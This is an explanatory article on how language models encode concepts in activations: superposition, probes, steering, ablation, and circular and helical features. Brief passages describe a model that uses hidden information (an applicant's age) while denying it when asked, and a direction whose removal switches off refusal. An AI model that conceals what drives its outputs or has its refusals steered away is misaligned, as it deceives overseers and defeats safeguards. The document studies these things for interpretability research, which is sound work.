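# How neural networks encode concepts in their activations, and how the hidden content is decoded

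## What an activation is, and what it means for its content to be hidden

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are the constants used in those steps. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers that can have thousands of entries. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position in the text.

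An activation can carry information about a concept that the model's written output doesn't reveal. "Concept" here means anything a person could name, such as "Spanish" or "this is a test". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly for any reusable unit of information, including units people have no word for. To find this hidden content, researchers have built probes, sparse autoencoders, vocabulary lenses, and models that translate activations into sentences.

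### From text to vector and back

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which the layers update in order. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

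Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector up into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to every entry there, and multiplies the result back down. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

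$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream once the attention part of layer $k$ has added its share.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

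*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the fragment "The keys on the table" as an example. To rank "are" above "is" as the next word, the network needs information at the position of "table" about whether the subject is singular or plural. Attention can carry that information forward from "keys", three words earlier.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, much less than the vector behind it can hold in its thousands of entries. The vector's contents remain available after the network outputs the token, because attention at later positions can still use what the network computed at earlier ones. A network can therefore compute something at one point in a text that doesn't affect its output until much later.

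### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

In a local code, the easiest kind to understand, each concept has its own unit, so one number in the vector rises for "Spanish" and another for "plural". In a distributed code, each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Eight on/off units can represent eight concepts in a local code but have 256 possible patterns in a distributed code, although two patterns may be hard to tell apart when they are combined.

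The distinction is older than transformers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, developed it within connectionism, the research programme that modelled thought with networks of simple units. They showed that a fixed number of on/off units, each covering a circular zone, encode a point in space more accurately when the zones are large and overlap, because each point then switches on a more distinctive combination of units. For a feature with $k$ parameters, accuracy is proportional to the zone's radius to the power $k-1$, so doubling the radius makes the code for a six-parameter feature 32 times as accurate. This works only while few features are present at once. Neuroscientists reached a similar idea by recording from the brain. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, found that single cells in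 primate motor cortex respond to a broad range of arm movements, yet the population as a whole predicted the direction of a movement. They read out the direction by treating each cell as a vector along its preferred direction, weighting it by the change in the cell's activity, and adding up the vectors. The same group later described such a code for 475 cells in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (1988). *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reports that, for visual motion, even cells that look uninformative alone can contribute.

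Transformers appear to rely heavily on distributed codes. Researchers often found that single neurons (individual entries in the wide middle layer of an MLP) responded to several concepts with no obvious connection. There is even less reason to expect single entries in the residual stream to be meaningful because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore mostly look for features, the units of the network's own code, as directions in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. A network may even hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

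### Hidden from the text, the distribution or the questioner

People say that an activation holds something "the output doesn't show", and they can mean quite different things by it.

Suppose a model has to say whether an email is a scam. It gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45, and the sampler picks "no". The near-tie is *hidden from the text*, but anyone with access to the probabilities can see it without using interpretability methods.

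Now suppose the instructions require every reply to start with "Hello". Just before that word, the network assigns nearly all the probability to "Hello", whatever the email contains. It may already have computed a verdict, but the verdict is *hidden from the distribution* at this position and affects it only a few tokens later. "Hidden" here means "without appreciable effect", because there are usually more logits than dimensions in the activation, so exact logits could in principle preserve faint traces of almost anything. In practice, the activation has plenty of room for content that barely affects the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

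Content is *hidden from questioning* if the model would not state it in answer to any later question. No finite test can establish this, because an untried question might still elicit the content, so a researcher can only list the questions that failed. A correct answer also does not prove that an earlier activation held the content. A model that identifies the scam when asked may have reached that verdict only then, by attending back to the email. Content can be hidden from questioning without being hidden from the distribution. If a model has learned to deny something under all questioning, the probabilities it assigns to the words of its denial may still carry information about what it is denying.

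### Present, decodable, used, reportable

Claims about the inside of a model should distinguish between four properties of information. Information is *present* in an activation if the activation varies with it at all. It is *decodable* if a given method, such as a linear classifier, can extract it. It is *used* if the model's computation depends on it, and *reportable* if the model can state it when asked.

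An invented example shows how these differ. A model reads a job application letter and grades it, and a researcher examines one of the model's activations at the end of the letter.

| Fact about the application | Present | Decodable by a linear reader | Used for the grade | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant has ten years' experience | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The letter uses British spelling | yes | yes | no | yes |
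| The applicant is probably over 60 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The letter has an odd number of commas | yes | no | no | no |

The row on age would worry an employer. A classifier can detect the applicant's age from the activation, and the grades change when the researcher removes that information, yet when asked, the model generates an answer that the letter gives no indication of age. In the spelling row, removing the information about British spelling doesn't change the grades, even though a classifier detects it easily. A researcher who relied on the classifier alone could wrongly conclude that the model uses spelling to grade.

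If information can be decoded from an activation, or the network uses it from there, it must be present in that activation. But the network may use information in a form that a linear reader cannot extract, and a reader may extract information that the network never uses. Researchers often look for information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Levine points out that a direction that predicts a property may only be correlated with what the network uses, and that only an intervention can show use. Barez and colleagues include causality in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

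It is still an open question whether models can report on their own activations, and there is evidence on both sides. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) no better than they predict that of other models.

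### Why presence alone says little

Presence is the easiest of these claims to establish. Once the weights are fixed, an activation is a deterministic function of the tokens up to its position. Under the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, no computation on $X$ can increase the mutual information between $X$ and some other variable $Y$, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each layer can therefore lose information about the input but cannot add any. This holds even when a model reads "the capital of France" and arrives at Paris, a word that is nowhere in the prompt, because the prompt already determines the answer. The weights supply the rule that leads from the prompt to the answer, and the layers apply it.

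So if presence were the standard, the raw text would beat every activation, and there would be no reason to look inside the model. What layers improve is how easily a reader with limited means can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may choose from, and define the usable information from $X$ to $Y$ as

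$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise the reader can achieve with predictors from $\mathcal{V}$ that take $X$ as input, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the predictors get no input. The difference is how much access to $X$ reduces the reader's average surprise. This reduction equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and is proportional to the fraction of variance that a linear regression explains if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

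Suppose a vector has two entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a property holds when the two agree. The vector determines whether the property holds, so it contains one full bit about it. But a linear reader gets no usable information, because neither entry, nor any weighted sum of the two, correlates with the property. If a layer multiplies the two entries and writes the product into a third, the total information is still one bit, but the linear reader can now use all of it. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages, whose contents can in principle be recovered in full, though a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from them. Decryption adds no information but makes much of it usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies this reasoning to features in general, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it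 to representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form, where total information may be high and usable information low.

Calling a property "decodable" is therefore incomplete until one names the reader, and the reader is hard to choose. A very simple reader misses whatever the network stores in a complicated form, but a very powerful one may compute the property itself. In the example above, a reader that can multiply would find the property in the two original entries, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had already done the computation. With few examples, a powerful reader may also fit chance patterns in the data. This matters a good deal when the decoder is itself a language model, because language models can infer so much on their own.

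### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation during a run and observing the output. Most of these interventions take one of the following forms.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activation, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Levine's example, $v$ steers toward the plural if adding it to the activation at the end of "The keys on the table" raises the log-probability of "are" relative to "is". Levine also cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which adding or subtracting a single direction turned refusal of users' requests on or off in several publicly released chat models.

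*Ablation* removes part of an activation. For a direction $v$ of length one, it usually replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which leaves no component along $v$. Some researchers instead set the component to its average value, which keeps the activation closer to what later layers normally receive. If the model relies on $v$ to tell whether the subject is singular or plural, ablation should weaken its preference for "are".

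*Patching* replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The key on the table", save the activation at some layer, and write it into the same place during a run on "The keys on the table". If "is" then becomes more likely relative to "are", the difference between the two prompts passed through that activation.

None of these is conclusive. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, especially when $\alpha$ is larger than anything that occurs in ordinary text. A failed ablation does not prove that the model made no use of the component, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one (the hydra effect). Patching inserts values that the network does produce, but a patched vector carries everything that differs between the two prompts, so experimenters prefer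 pairs that differ in a single word. Even when an intervention works cleanly, the model may also represent the behaviour in other ways, as Barez and colleagues caution about steering with the refusal direction.

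## How one vector holds many concepts at once

The standard model of how an activation stores concepts is a weighted sum. Each feature has its own direction, a vector $f_i$ of length one, and

$$h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_k f_k.$$

Here $k$ is the number of features active at that position, and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, with the active features numbered first. There are $n$ features in total, far more than the $d$ dimensions of $h$. For a Spanish sentence about a bridge, the sum might include a "Spanish" direction, a "bridge" direction and a few dozen others, while the directions for chess and tax law add nothing.

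The assumption that features behave this way is the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns only how the strengths are turned into a vector, so a network may need a long nonlinear computation to detect sarcasm and still record the result as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives some reasons to expect this format. Linear maps make up most of a network's arithmetic, and if a feature is a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. The paper also cites the well-known finding that in some word embeddings "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Most of the theory assumes the linear model, though there are apparent exceptions, such as days of the week laid out on a circle.

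Only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reader pays for the overlap in interference. To read feature $i$, one takes the dot product of $h$ with $f_i$:

$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The reader wants $a_i$. The rest is a contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to $f_i$.

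### Five features in a plane

The smallest instructive case, which Levine also uses, has five features in two dimensions. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so each is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 otherwise. Number the directions in order around the circle and let active features have strength 1. The five readings are then:

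| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Decoding works when feature 1 is active alone or when neighbouring features 1 and 2 are active together. In both cases, any threshold between 0.31 and 1 separates the active features from the inactive ones. In the second case, the readings for both features are too high, at 1.31, but this doesn't change which features are identified as active.

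The code fails when features 1 and 3 are on together. Their directions lie on either side of direction 2 and add up to 0.618 times direction 2, so feature 2 gives the strongest reading of the five even though it is absent. If features can take any strength, no decoder can distinguish "1 and 3 at full strength" from "2 at strength 0.618", because both produce the same vector. If features are always either off or at strength 1, a decoder that checks the vector's length can distinguish them, although a threshold on each reading still can't. Even the length-checking decoder fails when all five features are on, because the five directions add up to zero, which is also the vector when no features are on.

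So the code works well as long as few features are on at once, a condition called sparsity. Suppose each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then on together at about one in a thousand positions, and half of the pairs are neighbours, which cause no harm. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together at 81% of positions, and the pentagon would be nearly useless.

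The choice of decoder matters here too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller code, in which two on/off features share a single number, $h = a_1 - a_2$. A decoder can estimate feature 1 as the positive part of $h$ and feature 2 as the positive part of $-h$. It is wrong only when both features are on and cancel. If each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in $h$ comes from the other feature.

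### From a plane to thousands of dimensions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, unlike two random directions in a plane. Suppose the space is a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. A unit vector's squared components add up to 1, and for a random direction each has the same average, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/4,096. A typical cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

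Now let $k$ features be active at strength 1. The interference on any reading is a sum of about $k$ small terms with random signs. Many of these cancel, and the typical total grows only as the square root of $k$:

$$\text{typical interference} \approx \frac{\sqrt{k}}{64}.$$

That comes to 0.08 for 25 active features and 0.31 for 400. Suppose a reader tests a million features and counts each one as present if its reading is above 0.5. With 25 active, an absent feature passes only if its reading is more than six standard deviations above the mean, so hardly any vector would produce even one false alarm. With 400 active, about 5.5% of absent features pass, which gives roughly 55,000 false alarms alongside the 400 features actually present.

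Could a network do better by arranging its directions more cleverly? On average it hardly could. The Welch bound, a result from the 1970s that Shi and colleagues review, implies that the mean squared cosine among $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of this is only 0.2% below 1/64. The pentagon meets the bound exactly, but 1 and 3 can still be confused with 2, so a low average overlap doesn't guarantee a safe code.

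The number of features active at once matters much more than the total number. As Levine explains, if one tolerates cosines up to some small $\varepsilon$, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 d$. But this only guarantees that any two directions are well separated, and a feature's reading includes the summed interference from all the other active features. The average figures above can also mislead when the active features are an unlucky set. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, activating the 25 features closest to any absent feature adds about 1.7 to its reading, more than the reading of 1 it would have if present and alone. Random text would never produce that set by chance, but concepts in real text do not occur at random. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the features most likely to interfere are also the most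 likely to occur together.

### How many dimensions storage needs

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, gives a guarantee that covers unlucky sets too. Its decoder considers every list of strengths that would reproduce $h$ exactly and picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the directions roughly preserve the length of every combination of up to $2k$ features, this procedure recovers any $k$ active features without error. Random directions have that property with high probability once the number of dimensions is at least of order

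$$k \log \frac{n}{k}.$$

For a million features, the expression equals 265 when 25 are active and about 3,130 when 400 are active. Both figures still need multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. A stream of 4,096 dimensions therefore looks more than large enough for 25 active features, but it may not be enough for 400.

That decoder must solve an optimization problem for each vector. A single fixed linear map is a much weaker decoder. Shi and colleagues report a recent theorem by Garg and colleagues: a linear map that is accurate for every possible set of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. The theorem covers the worst possible set, so it is consistent with the square-root law above, which describes typical interference.

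There are $\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{25}$ ways to choose which 25 of a million features are active. Specifying one of them takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 415 bits, or a tenth of a bit per dimension. Specifying the strengths takes some more. If each entry is stored as a 16-bit number, the vector has 65,536 bits available. In practice, the code is limited by usable information, meaning what a computation as simple as the next layer can extract.

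### What small networks learn

None of this shows that a network trained in the ordinary way would store features like this. Elhage and colleagues set out to test it in 2022 with networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs $x$ whose $n$ entries stood for features. Each entry was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed $x$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, then tried to rebuild it:

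$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Each column $w_i$ of $W$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and its length is also learned. Training minimized the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on $S$. When the features were always on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the most important features, one for each dimension, at every level of sparsity. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, behaved similarly.

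The difference comes from how the two networks pay for interference. When a single feature $i$ is on at full strength, the error it causes in the readings of the others is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

The linear network has no ReLU in this expression, so any overlap, positive or negative, increases the loss. With the ReLU, negative overlap does not increase the loss, which is why opposite pairs appear first. A pentagon has some positive overlap between neighbours. A negative offset $b_j$ can cancel it, but also makes the readings for active features too low. Training still produces this arrangement when features are rare enough.

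In a further experiment with two features and one dimension, the researchers varied the features' sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The network either left that feature out, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The best solution switched abruptly between these options, which the researchers called a phase change. They also found triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes in larger networks, but warned that this regularity may partly result from their set-up. Two findings cited by Shi and colleagues support this warning. Scherlis and colleagues found that a slightly different objective favours one large shared block over many small polytopes, and Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features form clusters and cycles.

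Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, took the same kind of network to a scale where the geometry of a few vectors no longer matters. They used 10,000 features with 50 active on average, all equally important and equally frequent. At small widths, the network split the features into two groups, one with sizeable vectors and one with almost none, although nothing about the features distinguished them. As the width grew, more features gained a vector, until at a critical width all of them had one. If $E$ is the average number of active features, this critical width grows as

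$$E \log \frac{n}{E},$$

which has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound. Above the critical width, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. Below it, extra width helps only slowly, because most of the loss comes from features the network has dropped.

Guo and colleagues also tested features that occur with unequal frequency. The critical width then rises, and a network that is too narrow mostly drops the rare features. If language models behave the same way, a decoder may fail to find an obscure concept in a small model because the model does not encode it. But the researchers tested only the toy network, in which all features are independent and the only task is to reproduce the input.

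### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. For example, it may need to combine "the text is in Spanish" and "the text is about a bridge" with a logical AND. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how large a network must be to compute $m$ such ANDs at once when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition.

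Storing $m$ on/off features takes only about $\log m$ dimensions, as long as a fixed small number are active at once. Computing $m$ ANDs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that does the job with about $\sqrt{m}\,\log m$, so there is little room left between the lower bound and what is achievable. Turned around, a network with $d$ neurons can compute at most on the order of

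$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 4{,}096$ the expression comes to about two million, again up to an unknown constant.

The lower bound comes from counting tasks when the architecture is fixed and only the weights depend on the task. A task here is an ordered list of $m$ pairs of features to combine. The same pairs can be listed in $m!$ orders, and each order is a different task that needs different weights. The weights must therefore carry at least $\log_2 m!$ bits, which grows as $m \log m$. A network with a fixed number of layers, each a $d \times d$ matrix with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of $d^2$ bits, so $d^2$ must be at least of order $m \log m$. With a more careful argument, Adler and Shavit prove that this still holds if the network may get some of the inputs wrong. The limit doesn't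 apply to an activation, because an activation only records which features are on, and the instructions for what to do with them are stored in the weights.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, and a single fixed task can need a far smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair among $n$ features, roughly $n^2/2$ pairs, with a width that grows only as $\sqrt{n}$ times logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the bound because "all pairs" is always the same task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

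The method of Hänni and colleagues is easiest to follow when each input feature has its own entry in the input vector. Every neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both "Spanish" and "bridge" gives the value of "Spanish and bridge". Other active features also make some of those neurons fire, but when few features are on, these errors average out. Each AND is spread over many neurons, each of which helps compute many ANDs. The guarantee is for very large $n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For this version, the width includes a factor of $\log^8 n$, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

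Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable networks with random weights already make all pairwise ANDs readable by a linear map. A classifier that finds "Spanish and bridge" in a layer may therefore have found a by-product of the layer's arithmetic that no later layer uses.

Errors can also build up with depth, because each layer's interference becomes part of the next layer's input, and after enough layers they could overwhelm the signal. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors, although Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch. Adler and Shavit avoid the build-up by recovering the exact on/off values each time. In the most common case, where each input affects few outputs, their network routes the inputs of each AND operation into that operation's own channel, and the channels themselves are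 in superposition. Adler and colleagues later found traces of the same routing in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network that computes ANDs, concludes from the gap between storage and computation that models probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. The trained examples suggest that this pressure doesn't always lead to compression. Elhage and colleagues did find one clear success, a network that learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Several neurons contributed to each output. When one wrongly excited an output, another inhibited it, and the final ReLU removed what was left.

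Shi and colleagues review a later series of studies with less consistent results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task slightly mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared once they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, on a version of the task without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled only half of the features.

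When the researchers changed the penalty to the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes much more heavily, the network instead spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. So a small network can learn to compute in superposition, but whether it does depends on details of the objective as small as the exponent in the loss.

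Overlap between features affects a network's weights as well as its activations. If two features have similar directions, a weight that usefully connects to one also connects to the other, and an analyst sees a second connection that has no function. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a whole model works.

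### The evidence from language models

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present it as one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and use it to justify their method. They trained three sparse autoencoders, which learn candidate directions from activations, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

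These numbers are consistent with a few features being active at a time out of a very large set. If 300 features were active at equal strength in 4,096 dimensions, typical interference would be 0.27, which would make a simple threshold less reliable but still workable. However, the researchers choose the size of the set in advance, so these figures are not a count of the model's features. In the largest set, about 65% of the directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Shi and colleagues cite a similar caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, that learning 30 million directions would not establish that there are 30 million features, since many of them probably overlap.

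Superposition was meant to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons are rather weak evidence for it. If two features each lie along their own neuron's axis and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features' directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that such neurons can also arise by chance from initialization in networks with more than enough neurons for their features. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top-scoring texts for random directions often seem to share a theme, at about the same rate as those for real neurons.

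Better evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied the Pythia family of language models. In early layers they found neurons that each responded to a particular two-word phrase and to various unrelated ones. For one such phrase, the summed activations of three of these neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. We would expect this if the network stored the phrase as an overlapping pattern. They did not test the defining claim, that the layer holds more features than it has neurons.

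Overlap between concepts may also help explain how loss scales with network size. Liu and colleagues argued from a toy model that if overlap limits a network, its loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width, an exponent of 1. They then fitted openly available language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The match is encouraging, but the analysis treats each vocabulary token as one feature and measures overlap only in the unembedding, not in the middle layers, where most of the interesting content would be.

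Nobody has checked whether the theorems' conditions hold in a large model. It is also unclear how well the model itself can recover features from its activations. The compressed-sensing guarantee needs a decoder that solves an optimization problem for each vector, while a layer has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following earlier work at Anthropic, have argued that a network could not use features packed so tightly that only an iterative solver can separate them. If they are right, models should pack features more loosely than the theorems allow, but the argument has not been tested empirically.

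The recovery theorems also assume that the decoder knows the feature directions in advance. A researcher with a trained network has only the activations, and must work out both the directions and the strengths from them. Levine notes that the solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the directions, when few features are active at once and their combinations are well spread. In language models, features tend to occur together, which breaks that condition. A method that looks for separate directions may then merge two concepts into one.

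## Concepts stored as circles, curves and magnitudes

The linear model gives each concept one direction and a strength. That suits a property like "Spanish", but the days of the week form a cycle, and working out which day falls three days after Saturday depends on their order in it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months, in the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They identified these circles by grouping similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and plotting what each group contributed to the activations.

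A circle can always be described by two ordinary features, because every point in a plane is a sum of two directions. To rule out trivial cases, Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would be two separate features if they varied independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle can't vary independently, because their squares must add up to a constant.

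### Adding three days

In this example, Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each later day is a seventh of a turn further around, about 51.4 degrees. The last column of the table gives each day's projection onto a single direction tilted 13 degrees from Monday's.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Reading along one tilted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
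| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

Adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. For Saturday,

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix},$$

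which is Tuesday. The same matrix works for all seven days, with no special rule for passing the end of the week.

A linear readout of the first coordinate measures how close a day is to Monday, and a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday correctly. But Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62. Adding three days should turn Tuesday into Friday, at −0.90, and Sunday into Wednesday, at −0.22, so nothing computed from this reading alone can add three days. The tilted direction gives every day its own reading, but the closest two are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle, and no other tilt gives a wider minimum gap. The readings are also out of calendar order, and no single scaling and shift turns each day's reading into the reading for three days later.

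To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a circle. They moved the point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The models' answers therefore depend on the day that the circle encodes, but this doesn't show that the models compute the answer by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

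### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related shape for the numbers from 0 to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a line plus four circles:

$$h_a \approx u\,a + \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \left( v_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + w_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \right),$$

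where $u$, $v_T$ and $w_T$ are fitted vectors. They call this a generalized helix, since a point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. On the circle with period 100, 47 and 48 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle and on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. The short periods thus make neighbouring numbers easy to tell apart, and the long period and the line show roughly how large a number is.

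In their main test, the researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix vector for a different number, and measured how much the logit for the new answer rose. In GPT-J, the largest rise at any layer averaged 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. The nine directions that captured the most variance gave 6.13, and a polynomial curve with as many terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

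A network that has the sines and cosines for $a$ and $b$ can compute those for $a+b$ with identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, which is equivalent to rotating one point by the other's angle. In GPT-J, attention copies the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. The helix also did worse than the nine directions on tasks such as multiplying by 1.5, so number activations probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

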